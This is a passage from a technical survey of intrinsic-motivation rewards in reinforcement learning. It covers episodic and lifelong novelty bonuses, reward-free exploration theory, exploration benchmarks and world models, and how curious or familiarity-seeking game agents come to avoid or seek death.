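### Ways to measure episodic novelty

An episodic count still needs a definition of "the same state". Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, define it by travel time: an observation is new if the agent would need more than a few steps to reach it from anything it remembers from this episode. They train a network on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience to tell whether few or many steps separate them. Its output is close to 1 for pairs within easy reach of each other and close to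 0 for distant ones. The bonus is

b = α(β − C)

where C is a high value among the network's outputs for the current observation and each remembered one. Savinov and colleagues use the 90th percentile, because a single mistaken match could distort the maximum. The constant α sets the size of the bonus, and β sets its sign. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a place within easy reach of memory (C = 0.9) costs the agent 0.4, and a distant one (C = 0.1) earns it 0.4. If the agent can end an episode early, β = 1 works better, since it keeps the bonus from going negative.

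The agent adds an observation to its memory only if the bonus exceeds a threshold. If it stored every observation, the current one would always be within reach of the one before it, so nothing would ever count as new.

This definition also handles the television that the agent can switch to a random channel. The new picture may be unpredictable, but it is only one step away from the old one, so the agent gets no bonus for seeing it. Savinov and colleagues tested the method in randomly generated 3-D mazes, where each visit to the goal gave a reward of 10. The table shows averages over 30 runs.

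| Bonus | Task reward, distant goal | Area covered, no task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 191 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 72 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 475 |
| Reachability, network trained along with the policy | 40.5 | 472 |
| New positions, using the agent's true coordinates | 54.3 | 796 |

Without a task reward, the ICM agent covered less ground than an agent with no bonus. It kept firing its gun because the shots changed the picture. Taking the gun away hardly helped. ICM covered 87, compared with 217 for no bonus, and the agent tended to get stuck close to walls with varied textures. The last row is an episodic count with perfect information about position, so the gap between it and the rows above shows how much coverage could still improve with a better measure of "the same place".

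A state can also be far from everything in memory and still not be worth visiting. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) gives the example of an empty dead-end alley. The reachability bonus rewards the agent for walking to the end, because the end is many steps from anything in memory, even though the agent could have predicted what is there. The paper's own method uses a world model to add predictable nearby states to the memory before the agent visits them, so the agent gets no bonus for the walk.

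Raileanu and Rocktäschel's method, RIDE, rewards the size of the change that an action causes:

r = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N_ep(sₜ₊₁)

Here φ gives the features of a state, trained much as in ICM, and N_ep is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during this episode. Opening a door changes the features much more than bumping into a wall does. The numerator doesn't shrink as the agent learns, which is the main difference from prediction error. The denominator discourages the agent from repeatedly opening and closing the same door. The policy uses a separate set of features, because otherwise the agent could raise its reward by moving its features further apart.

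In MiniGrid, a collection of generated grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, Raileanu and Rocktäschel compared RIDE with a count bonus, RND, ICM and the underlying learning algorithm with no bonus. Only RIDE solved the hardest tasks they tried. They also report that RIDE resists the noisy-TV problem, although features trained as in ICM don't filter out noise that the agent can trigger.

Counting states within an episode fails too if no state repeats even there, as with camera images. E3B, published in 2022, replaces the count with the elliptic bonus described earlier, but sums only over the current episode:

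b = φₜᵀ (Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ φₜ

The sum covers the features φᵢ of all earlier steps in the episode, and λ is the small added constant. E3B leaves out the square root, so a state with a feature that no other state shares earns a reward of 1/(N_ep + λ), where N_ep now counts only earlier visits. With λ = 0.1, the value Henaff and colleagues used, the reward is 10 for the first visit, 0.91 for the second and 0.48 for the third, so almost all of it comes from the first.

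### Combining the two clocks

NovelD, which Tianjun Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, rewards the agent for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar ground:

b = max(0, RND(sₜ₊₁) − c × RND(sₜ)) if this is the first visit to sₜ₊₁ in the episode, and otherwise 0

RND(s) is the error of random network distillation, so the difference measures lifelong novelty, while the first-visit condition is episodic. Suppose the error is 0.2 in a familiar room and 1.0 in an unfamiliar one. With c = 1, the agent earns 0.8 for stepping through the door and nothing for walking further into the new room. With c = 0.1, the value Henaff and colleagues used, it earns 0.98 and 0.90 for the same two steps. At that setting, NovelD is close to a plain RND bonus given once per episode for each state.

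An earlier version, *BeBold* (2020), solved the 12 most difficult MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps, while every baseline scored zero on half of the tasks tested. One of those baselines, AMIGo, does better with 500 million steps, so BeBold's advantage is partly that it learns faster. BeBold also beat the baselines by a large margin on NetHack.

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had adults play Crafter, a Minecraft-like game with a new map every episode, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. The adults did better on all five measures of exploration than agents trained for a million steps with intrinsic rewards, including NovelD. But the adults already knew what trees and pickaxes are for, so the gap can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

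Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, multiply an episodic bonus by a lifelong one:

r = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The episodic part is an approximate count bonus. The agent stores the features of every observation in the episode, finds the stored ones nearest to the current observation, and adds up their similarities K:

r_episodic = 1 / (√ΣK + 0.001), with K = 0.001 / (d²/d_m² + 0.001)

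where d is the distance to a neighbour and d_m² is the usual squared distance between neighbours. An exact repeat has K = 1, so four exact repeats give a bonus of about 1/√4 = 0.5. If ten neighbours are all at the usual distance, each has K of about 0.001 and the bonus is 9.9.

The lifelong factor α is 1 when the RND error is average, and rises by 1 for each standard deviation above that. The method clips α between 1 and 5, so lifelong novelty can multiply the episodic bonus by up to five but can never reduce it. In each new episode, the agent still receives a bonus for reaching a place it has visited thousands of times, which explains the method's name.

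The features come from an inverse model, as in ICM, and this choice affects how the agent explores. Badia and colleagues put agents without a task reward in mazes that changed every episode and whose walls changed colour at every step, so an agent could stay in one spot and still see something new. With learned features, the agent searched each maze branch by branch and backtracked from dead ends. With random features, or with RND alone, agents learned only to avoid hitting the walls, which ended the episode.

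This bonus never disappears, so it would permanently distort the agent's goal. Never Give Up therefore trains 32 policies in one network, each weighting the bonus between 0 and 0.3, and uses the policy with weight 0 to play for points. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, a version with a single exploring policy averaged −9.4, and the full agent averaged 19.6.

Removing one part at a time shows what each clock contributes. The scores are averages over three runs of 35 billion frames.

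| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 | 2,000 |
| Lifelong only (RND) | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 | 2,700 |
| Episodic only, one policy | 3,000 | 15,200 | 40,600 | 46 |
| Both, one policy | 8,700 | 9,400 | 60,600 | 876 |
| Both, 32 policies | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 | 1,700 |

The lifelong part accounts for most of the gain on Montezuma's Revenge, and only agents with the episodic part scored on Pitfall. Adding the lifelong part seems to have lowered the Pitfall score, perhaps because many of the game's rooms look alike and an on-screen timer makes familiar rooms look new. But the 15,200 score has a standard deviation of 9,400, so the drop may be due to chance. These tests didn't use sticky actions, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Go-Explore's.

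Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) built on this agent in *Agent57*. They gave the task reward and the bonus separate networks, and had the agent choose among its 32 policies using a version of the UCB bandit rule that considers only recent episodes. A simple test shows why the separation helps. A coin in an empty room is worth 1 point, and taking it ends the episode. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for novelty visits every square except the coin's. A single network struggled to learn both as the weight on the bonus rose.

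Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up. It passed the first 51 within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, about 41 years of continuous play, for the last, Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) used the same combination of episodic and lifetime novelty in a far more efficient agent. Keller and colleagues compared 24 rewards for preparing agents for later tasks, and this one worked best in image-based worlds where skills build on one another.

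*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated fruit fly with recordings of real flies. It extends an earlier zebrafish model by training the simulated fly with 20 intrinsic rewards, including Never Give Up, which combines novelty within an episode with novelty over a lifetime. The best match was DIAYN, a competence reward for learning several distinguishable behaviours, so the study doesn't favour combining the two kinds of novelty.

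### Which clock suits which world?

The MultiRoom results suggest that lifelong bonuses suit fixed worlds and episodic bonuses suit changing ones, but Henaff and colleagues found that this rule is too simple. Some of their further tests counted the game's text messages, such as "The door opens!", instead of positions. The last column shows results for the two bonuses multiplied together.

| Task | Maps | What the agent counts | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
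|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | one | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| MultiRoom | always new | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MultiRoom | always new | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| KeyRoom | always new | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In MultiRoom, basing the lifelong bonus on messages instead of positions took the agent from complete failure to near-perfect success, although every map was still new. Henaff and colleagues attribute this to whether valuable states have similar features across maps. The goal's coordinates change with every map, so an agent that has used up the bonus in one corner may ignore that corner on a later map where it contains the goal. A message that a door has opened signals progress on every map, so learning to seek it out on old maps helps the agent on new ones.

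An episodic bonus doesn't require valuable states to stay in one place, but the agent has to cover the whole feature space in every episode. Corridors has several dead ends, and an agent can explore the same ones in each episode without losing any of the bonus. It averages 0.10 there, but results vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

The same pattern appeared with images. In Habitat, a simulator with realistic scans of 1,000 indoor spaces, E3B explored unfamiliar houses well, while the lifelong bonuses, ICM and RND, did poorly. On Montezuma's Revenge, RND did well and E3B did poorly. Multiplying the E3B and RND bonuses nearly matched RND on Montezuma's Revenge. In Habitat, the product beat the lifelong bonuses but did worse than E3B alone. The product is a reasonable choice for a designer who doesn't know how much the episodes have in common, but one who does know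 can sometimes do better by using only episodic or only lifelong novelty.

On 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B's episodic bonus by the lifelong bonus from RND or NovelD clearly improved the median score over E3B alone, while adding them didn't help. Henaff and colleagues suggest that this is because the lifelong bonus shrinks throughout training, while the episodic one starts afresh in every episode. The lifelong bonus therefore soon becomes too small to matter in a sum, but in a product it still affects which of two states gets the larger bonus, however small it becomes.

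## Does exploring without a task prepare an agent for later tasks?

Suppose the agent in the three-room world explores for a while and then gets the task of entering rooms that display a 1, earning one point each time. Room A always displays 0. Room B alternates between 0 and 1 at every step, whether or not the agent enters. Room C displays 0 or 1 by coin flip. An agent that has learned room B's rule can enter B when a 1 is due and C at the other steps, which earns an average of 0.75 points per step. An agent that spent its exploration watching the coin flips doesn't know the rule, and if it can't learn anything more, it can expect only 0.5 points per step.

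Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. In the exploration phase, the agent plays K episodes of H steps each and records what happens, but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it is then given a reward function and, without acting further, must compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The same data must work for every reward function, even one chosen to expose gaps in the data, and the problem is to find how small K can be. One practical motive is that designers often revise a reward function many times before an agent behaves as they want, and an ordinary algorithm would have to collect new data after each revision.

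### Reaching every state that matters

If even the policy best at reaching a state gets there only once in a million episodes, the agent can't collect much data there. It also loses almost nothing by ignoring the state, because no policy could earn much reward there on average. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. With S states and H steps, the agent ignores at most SH pairs of state and step, and reaching any one of them could add at most H to the total reward. Setting δ to ε/(2SH²) therefore limits the total expected loss to ε/2.

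Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An existing reinforcement learning algorithm then finds policies that get there as often as possible.
2. It changes these policies so that they take a random action on arrival, which gives the agent data on every action.
3. It repeatedly picks a policy at random from the whole collection, runs it and records the episode.
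4. It estimates from these records how often each action leads to each next state. For any reward function, it then plans in the resulting model.

With A actions, and leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the number of episodes is at most of the order of

H⁵S²A / ε²

Jin and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes to offer the same guarantee, so a better method could improve only the dependence on episode length.

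An agent that knows its reward function from the start needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes. Being ready for every task therefore takes S times as many episodes in the worst case, or 400 times as many in a world with as many states as the 20 by 20 Deep Sea grid. To see why, suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 states with nearly equal probability. If the agent knows what each state is worth, it only has to estimate the action's average value, which takes about 1/ε² tries however many states there are. If it doesn't know, it has to estimate all 1,000 probabilities, because a later task might reward exactly the states whose probabilities the agent got slightly wrong. That takes about 1,000/ε² tries.

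Exploring without a task requires much less extra data if the list of possible tasks is limited. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm for N possible reward functions that needs data in proportion to S log N instead of S². For a million tasks, the natural logarithm of N is only about 14. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) argues that no extra data is needed in linear Markov decision processes, where transition probabilities depend linearly on known features of the state and action.

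Later algorithms look more like the curious agents of the previous sections. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) reduces the error in the agent's value estimates for all policies and reward functions at once, instead of targeting one state at a time. In *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the exploration reward is the agent's own uncertainty divided by the length of the episode. Another method uses a bonus of 1/n instead of 1/√n. Kolter and Ng showed that when a bonus shrinks this fast, a task reward can cause the agent to stop exploring too early, but here there is no task reward.

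### Eight rewards and no clear winner

Experiments usually set an easier problem than the theory does, letting the agent practise once it has a task. *URLB*, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), standardised this test with twelve tasks for three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. An agent explores for up to 2 million steps with only an intrinsic reward, then has 100,000 steps to learn a task. Its score is a percentage of what the same learning algorithm achieves after training on that task for 2 million steps.

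Laskin and colleagues tested eight intrinsic rewards in the same agent, including ICM, random network distillation (RND) and ensemble disagreement. The best methods scored between 40% and 70%. Two entropy rewards, APT and ProtoRL, did best when the agent received exact measurements of its body, while ICM did best when it received camera images.

An agent that skipped exploration was competitive with most of the others when given exact measurements but did worse when given images, which suggests that part of the benefit of exploring is learning to interpret images. Exploring for longer didn't reliably help, since scores on later tasks stayed the same or fell in 9 of 18 comparisons.

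### What to keep when the task arrives

The benchmark's agents had no world model to carry over. They kept a policy and a value network trained to maximise the intrinsic reward, along with an image encoder if they used one. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) that the agents adapted poorly because these parts were trained for a reward that no longer applied. A world model learns what actions do, which stays the same when the reward changes. When Rajeswar and colleagues put similar intrinsic rewards into DreamerV2, an agent with a world model, results improved with longer exploration for all three families of reward.

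They also tested which parts of the agent to keep. Keeping the world model helped most, while keeping the value network consistently hurt because it had learned to predict a different reward. Keeping the policy helped the walker and especially the four-legged robot, which earn some reward for almost any useful movement. It hurt the arm, which earns reward only near a target, probably because an exploring policy keeps moving away from where it started. The table shows average scores on the benchmark's twelve tasks, learned from images.

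| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| DreamerV2 without exploration | 28% |
| Disagreement, no world model | 39% |
| Plan2Explore | 77% |
| Plan2Explore with better adaptation | 89% |
| Full method | 94% |

"Better adaptation" means keeping only the useful parts and planning with the world model at every step. The full method also replaces Plan2Explore's disagreement reward with another measure of surprise. Better adaptation added 12 points with the same kind of exploration, while changing the reward added only 5.

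Even these agents don't meet the standard that Jin and colleagues set. Given a reward predictor but no practice on the task, they did better than an agent that had practised for 100,000 steps without exploring first, but much worse than they did after practising themselves. The test also favoured world models, because the environment was almost identical in both phases, as Rajeswar and colleagues point out. In a separate test, they added delays, noise and changes to the robot's body after exploration. After 100,000 steps of practice, agents that had explored first still did better than agents that had started from scratch.

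### Goals given as pictures

A user may find it easier to show an agent what to achieve than to write a reward function. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEXA, an agent built for this purpose. It trains two policies, an explorer and an achiever, inside one world model. The explorer looks for situations where an ensemble's predictions disagree, as in Plan2Explore. The achiever practises reaching images picked at random from everything the agent has seen. Afterwards, a user provides a goal image and the achiever tries to reach it without further training.

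The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal. Mendonca and colleagues tried two: the similarity between the current latent state and the goal's, and the predicted number of steps between them. They tested the agent on 40 goal images. The table shows the percentage of goals it reached, along with the results of two earlier methods rebuilt on the same world model.

| Agent | Kitchen | Two blocks | Four-legged robot | Walker |
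|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, predicted steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| LEXA, similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| Dynamic distance learning, no explorer | 0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| Copying its own past successes, with LEXA's explorer | 0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |

Measuring how similar the current image is to the goal image works well when the goal is a body pose. In the kitchen, the robot can make the images more similar just by moving its arm into position, so it ignores the kettle and the cupboard. Counting the steps needed to reach the goal corrects this, because the arm can move anywhere in a few steps and so its position adds little to the count.

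The agent in the last row had LEXA's explorer and still reached few goals, which shows that good exploration is not enough. But the explorer was necessary, since LEXA never discovered the more interesting block tasks without it.

### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

These studies used different agents, so they can't show which intrinsic reward is best. Keller and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 24 rewards in the same DreamerV3 agent. Nine were for curiosity, four for entropy and eleven for competence. The rewards could affect the world model only through the data the agent collected.

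They combined each reward with three ways of learning the latent state: reconstructing the current observation, predicting the encoding of the next observation, and matching the encoding of the current observation. The last two also discourage redundant features.

After exploration, each agent learned task policies inside its world model, without collecting any data for the task. On 25 control tasks where the input was body measurements, many of the agents did as well as an agent trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a survival game played from images, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score, even after exploring for 5 million steps instead of 1 million. A Craftax player has to gather materials to make the tools it needs to gather other materials, so a model of one stage is of little use for predicting the next. Many entropy and competence rewards did no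 better than random exploration in Craftax.

When a walker explored from camera images in an environment meant for standing, some of its world models let it walk and run about as well as a walker trained on those tasks, so images alone don't explain the difference.

Curiosity was the strongest family of rewards overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all 24 rewards in six settings on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged the four best in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competence 53. They used the same results to choose those four rewards and the way of learning the latent state, which favours families with more members. Entropy had only four members, so its average included its worst reward. Competence had the most members and still came last, so family size can't explain its low score.

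#### Adapting with practice

In another test, the agents kept their world model and recorded experience but practised with a new task policy. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the agent that had explored with Never Give Up scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The agent from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to reach the same score.

This saving doesn't count the 5 million steps of exploration. With those included, exploring first takes 5.5 million steps for a single task, more than training on it directly. If the same exploration saved as much on a second task, the two tasks together would take 6.0 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without. Exploring without a task is therefore worthwhile only when the agent will reuse its model, or when steps without a task require fewer resources than steps with one.

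Keller and colleagues suggest that Never Give Up did well because its two kinds of novelty give the agent memory on different timescales. Their version provides only limited evidence for this, because they trained the exploration policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps and the episodic bonus compared states only within each sequence, not across a whole episode.

#### Simple and elaborate rewards

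Simple disagreement beat two more elaborate estimates of information gain, just as plain latent prediction error beat ICM and C-TeC. The average gain from exploring beforehand was 19.8% with disagreement, 18.0% with MAX and 10.7% with CIG, which avoids rewarding a plan twice for the same discovery. CIG had outperformed Plan2Explore in the CIG paper, but that comparison measured success at exploring rather than performance on a later task.

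Extra components helped in two cases. Adding episodic novelty to RND, as Never Give Up does, raised the gain from 20.1% to 23.8%. Among the entropy rewards, ProtoRL gained 25.8%, while a simpler variant of APT lost 1.7%. ProtoRL had the largest of these gains and isn't a curiosity method, so a designer can't choose a reward by its family alone.

#### When more imagined practice hurts

Keller and colleagues also trained the task policy inside the world model for 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates before it practised in the real environment. For the walker, more updates improved the score before and after real practice. In Craftax, 50,000 updates gave a better score before practice than 5,000 did, but a worse score after it. With 500,000 updates, the score before practice didn't improve further, and the score after practice was much worse.

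Their explanation is that the Craftax model is accurate in familiar situations but poor at predicting the transitions needed to get further. A policy that trains in it for too long settles into behavior the model already predicts well, then fails to find anything new. The result for 500,000 updates is harder to interpret because those policies had trained during exploration, while the model was still changing, whereas the others were new policies trained in a finished model.

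The comparison has further limits. Keller and colleagues rewrote every method to fit DreamerV3, so a low score may reflect the adaptation rather than the original idea. All the environments were simulated. In a simulated kitchen, the RND agent learned to open the microwave every time, but none of the 24 rewards produced an agent that could open the hinged cabinet.

### Gathering pictures for a vision model

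In these experiments, agents learned a world model for use in a later task. A curious robot can also collect data to improve its own vision. Zarifis and colleagues designed DySCOVER to do this with simulated robot arms. Its reward combined adjusted prediction error with a reward for images that were hard to reconstruct. They tested the resulting vision model on 3,000 images of the robot in random positions.

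Random movements led to 26% more reconstruction error than rewarding the robot only for images that were hard to reconstruct. DySCOVER matched the final accuracy of this simpler reward after about 4 million steps instead of 10 million. It kept its advantage when the robot could store only 16,000 images instead of 200,000. The improvement was smaller on a different arm, at 9.5%.

The most informative test added objects to the scene after the robot had learned about its own body. Over another million steps, the robot moved objects more than 5 cm about 18% more often with DySCOVER than with the simpler reward. DySCOVER's reconstruction error was also 17% lower on the parts of the image that showed objects and 24% lower on those that showed the robot. An agent with the simpler reward still did worse when it started from DySCOVER's vision model, so a better starting point doesn't fully explain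 the difference. Zarifis and colleagues haven't yet tested whether better reconstruction helps a robot to plan or handle objects.

### Would other data do as well?

Exploration is only one source of data for a world model, and video is far more plentiful. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes pretraining on unlabelled data as the natural starting point. In the three-room world, the agent could learn room B's rule as well from a recording as from a visit, because its actions don't affect the numbers.

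Recordings of movement leave out the commands that produced it, which a robot needs to learn if it has to move things. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that visually rich features can transfer poorly to control if training doesn't preserve the consequences of actions. In *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories*, Alles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer a hidden action from each pair of observations, then use a small set of recordings with known actions to link these hidden actions to real commands. A model can therefore learn much of what it needs from passive data, but it still needs some experience of acting.

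Data from a task has the opposite weakness. It shows the effects of only those actions that the task calls for. When Sekar and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah only to run forward, its model was of little use for running backward.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) compared several sources of data. They pretrained a world model with 350 million parameters on recordings from 200 simulated tasks, then adapted it to ten new tasks with 50 episodes per task from each source. Their curious agent chose plans for which the model's predictions looked unreliable. To measure this, they decoded a predicted latent state into an image, encoded the image again and checked how much the state had changed, adjusting for the amount of motion in the scene. The table shows average task performance on a scale from 0 to 1, where a random agent scores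 0.118.

| New data | Performance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

With data collected through curiosity, before the task was known, the agent achieved about 90% of the performance it achieved with expert data. It did worse with data from random actions than with no new data. These averages come from only three test episodes per task, so the small differences are uncertain. The combined set also had the advantage of being larger.

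The test also favoured expert data because Hansen and Wang measured performance on the tasks the experts had practised. A successful agent encounters a narrow range of situations. An expert's recordings cover that range, while a curious agent spreads its 50 episodes more widely. But collecting expert data requires knowing the task and having a person or policy that can already do it.

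## What do agents do when novelty is their only reward?

Before it is given a task, a curious agent follows only its own reward, yet it can look as though it is trying to win. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues hid the game score from their agents, and in most games the score went up anyway. To explain this, we need to look at how much prediction error, and therefore reward, each behaviour gave the agent.

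### Playing without a score

In Super Mario Bros., Burda and colleagues' agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The part of a level behind Mario is familiar, so most of the remaining prediction error lies ahead, past the enemies and pits. The 2017 ICM agent had a similar reward but got stuck at a pit in the first level, so curiosity alone doesn't explain this success. Burda and colleagues also used a different learning algorithm and trained for about 100 times as long. Their best agent played 2,048 copies of the game in parallel. It explored much more of the game than an agent playing 128 copies did in the same number of updates, but it also collected 16 times as much experience.

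In Pong, the agent's games against the built-in opponent became longer while its score levelled off, so it was maximising bounces rather than points. This makes sense for an agent rewarded only for novelty, since a point ends the rally and returns the ball to a familiar position.

Burda and colleagues then used curiosity to train both players. One network controlled both paddles, and both sides gained from keeping the ball in play. The rallies eventually got so long that the emulator broke. It began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions. The sudden jump in game length at that point therefore doesn't reflect better play.

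The agents also learned behaviour that looked useful in the two robot tasks. In the juggling task, the agent controlled a single paddle and learned to intercept two balls and hit them when they came near. A ball that has just been hit is harder to predict than one lying still. In the other task, an ant-like robot with eight joints learned something like walking, probably because the view soon becomes predictable if the robot doesn't move. The evidence for walking is weaker than for juggling. Burda and colleagues could count bounces, but they relied on a video of the ant because its standard score measures progress along a track, and a curious ant may go in any direction.

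### When the score and the novelty part ways

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because designers guide players by showing them new things as they make progress, so an agent that looks for new things tends to make progress too. In Breakout, for example, each brick the agent hits earns points and leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks.

Agents trained on random network distillation (RND) without access to the score consistently found more than half of the rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Their scores rose at first because they had to pick up keys, which are worth points, to get through doors. But the scores didn't stay high, because an agent rewarded only for novelty has no reason to keep picking up the same key once that is routine. Burda and colleagues report a best score of 6,700 in four out of five runs.

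The explanation also implies that curiosity should fail in games where finding something new doesn't earn points. In some Atari games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent explores, or that the agent may explore inefficiently. Only the first possibility supports their theory about designers, which they didn't test directly. If the theory is right, we can learn little from good results in games about how curious agents would do in environments that nobody designed to be explored.

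### Why did the agents avoid dying?

For the agents in the 54-environment study, the only cost of dying was a return to the familiar start of the game.

An agent rewarded only for novelty can lose much of its expected reward by dying, even if nobody programmed a penalty for death. Suppose it earns a curiosity reward of 1 per step in the newest part of a game, and nothing on the 200 steps of familiar ground that lead there. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent dies, the same rewards begin 200 steps later and are worth only 0.99²⁰⁰ × 100, or about 13. Dying therefore reduces its expected reward by about 87%.

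Self-preservation is a by-product of seeking novelty here, and it depends on what happens after death. If death led to an unfamiliar world that gave a reward of 2 per step, dying would be worth about 200, and the same agent would learn to die as soon as possible. The survival game Crafter is partly like this. When players die, the game puts them in a new random world, but it also takes away their tools and materials, which they need to see some parts of the game. Human players can be curious about death too, and one person who played Crafter for a study by Lidayan and colleagues considered trying to "figure out what happens when i die".

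Agents may also avoid death without avoiding danger. In the RND experiments, where agents also received the game score as a reward, they often kept interacting with hazards after collecting all the points they could reliably get. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent would jump back and forth over a moving skull, step between laser gates, and get on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in Pitfall.

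Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because dangerous situations are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones. An agent may spend thousands of frames on solid floor and only a few in the air above a skull, so the predictor network gets much less practice on the skull frames. The discounting example suggests a second reason, which is that an agent that has already seen everything safe loses little future reward by dying.

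### Rewarding familiarity instead

If seeking novelty can keep an agent alive, it might seem that avoiding novelty would do the opposite. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this by rewarding agents for familiar states. Their agent keeps a density model p of the states it has met in the current episode, and its reward for reaching state s is

r = log p(s)

This is the negative of surprise, so common states earn more than rare ones.

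In the three-room world, the agent goes to room A and stays there. If it always enters room A, p approaches 1 and the reward approaches ln 1 = 0, the highest possible. In room C, each number appears half the time, so the reward is about ln 0.5 = −0.69 per visit. Room B gives the same reward even if the agent knows its rule, because p measures how common a display is, not whether the agent could have predicted it.

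Berseth and colleagues call an environment stable if little changes unless the agent acts deliberately. They argue that the real world is mostly unstable because weather, accidents and other agents constantly create surprises, so an agent has to work to keep things familiar. They compared their method with ICM and RND in games and on a simulated humanoid robot, without giving any of the agents a task reward.

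| Environment | Rewarded for familiar states | Rewarded for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clears rows and learns to avoid losing | builds ever more varied patterns of blocks |
| Doom, with enemies throwing fireballs | dodges the fireballs | does worse as training continues |
| Humanoid sliding towards a cliff | braces itself at the edge | jumps off |
| Humanoid on a pedestal, under attack from flying objects | stays on top | jumps off |
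| Humanoid on a moving treadmill | jumps forward to stay on longer | rolls around |

In Tetris, the familiarity agent matched an agent trained directly to avoid losing. A nearly empty board looks much the same from one moment to the next, while a growing pile of blocks keeps forming new patterns. In the cliff and pedestal environments, novelty had the opposite effect than in Atari. Falling puts the robot's body into many unusual positions, so the novelty agents maximised the number and variety of their falls.

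Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because they were unstable, which favours their method. They measured instability by comparing how varied an agent's states were when it sought familiarity, sought novelty or acted at random. Tetris and Space Invaders counted as unstable. Most of the Atari games they checked were not clearly unstable, and they expected their method to do poorly on those.

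Agents rewarded only for novelty or only for familiarity can learn to stay alive, even though neither reward is explicitly for survival. A novelty agent tries to stay alive when death leads back to something familiar, and a familiarity agent does so when dying would be a surprise. Either can also learn to seek death. A familiarity agent would do this if death led to a blank screen that never changed. So we can't infer an agent's reward just from seeing it avoid destruction, and a designer can't count on either reward to keep an agent out of harm.

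Rewards for familiarity and novelty can also work together, because Berseth and colleagues measure familiarity within an episode, while the novelty bonuses cover the agent's whole lifetime. In a maze with pursuing enemies, a safe room lay behind doors whose positions changed every episode. An agent rewarded only for familiarity didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added count bonus, the agent found it, and then accepted more surprise early in each episode, while searching for the doors, in return for much less later. A novelty bonus also helped the humanoid walk better on the treadmill, but it made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal.

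### People and agents in the same game

Lidayan and colleagues published the final version of their Crafter comparison in November 2026. It covers 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12, and 13 agents for each kind of reward. The adults again did better than the agents with intrinsic rewards, but the children's results were closer to the agents'. Agents with the NovelD reward matched the children on every measure except how much of the map they covered. The children did better than agents with an entropy reward on all but one measure.

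Another group of agents received a reward for each achievement in the game, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. These agents reached about the same average share of achievements per life as the adults. The learning algorithm could therefore reach that level with a suitable reward, which suggests that the intrinsic rewards limited the other agents' performance.

Lidayan and colleagues then asked what the successful explorers had in common. They calculated three quantities for each player: the entropy of the states visited, the empowerment experienced, and an estimate of information gain based on counts. Trying an action for the nth time in the same situation adds

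ln(1 + n) − ln(n)

to the information gained, which is 0.69 for the first attempt and 0.01 for the hundredth.

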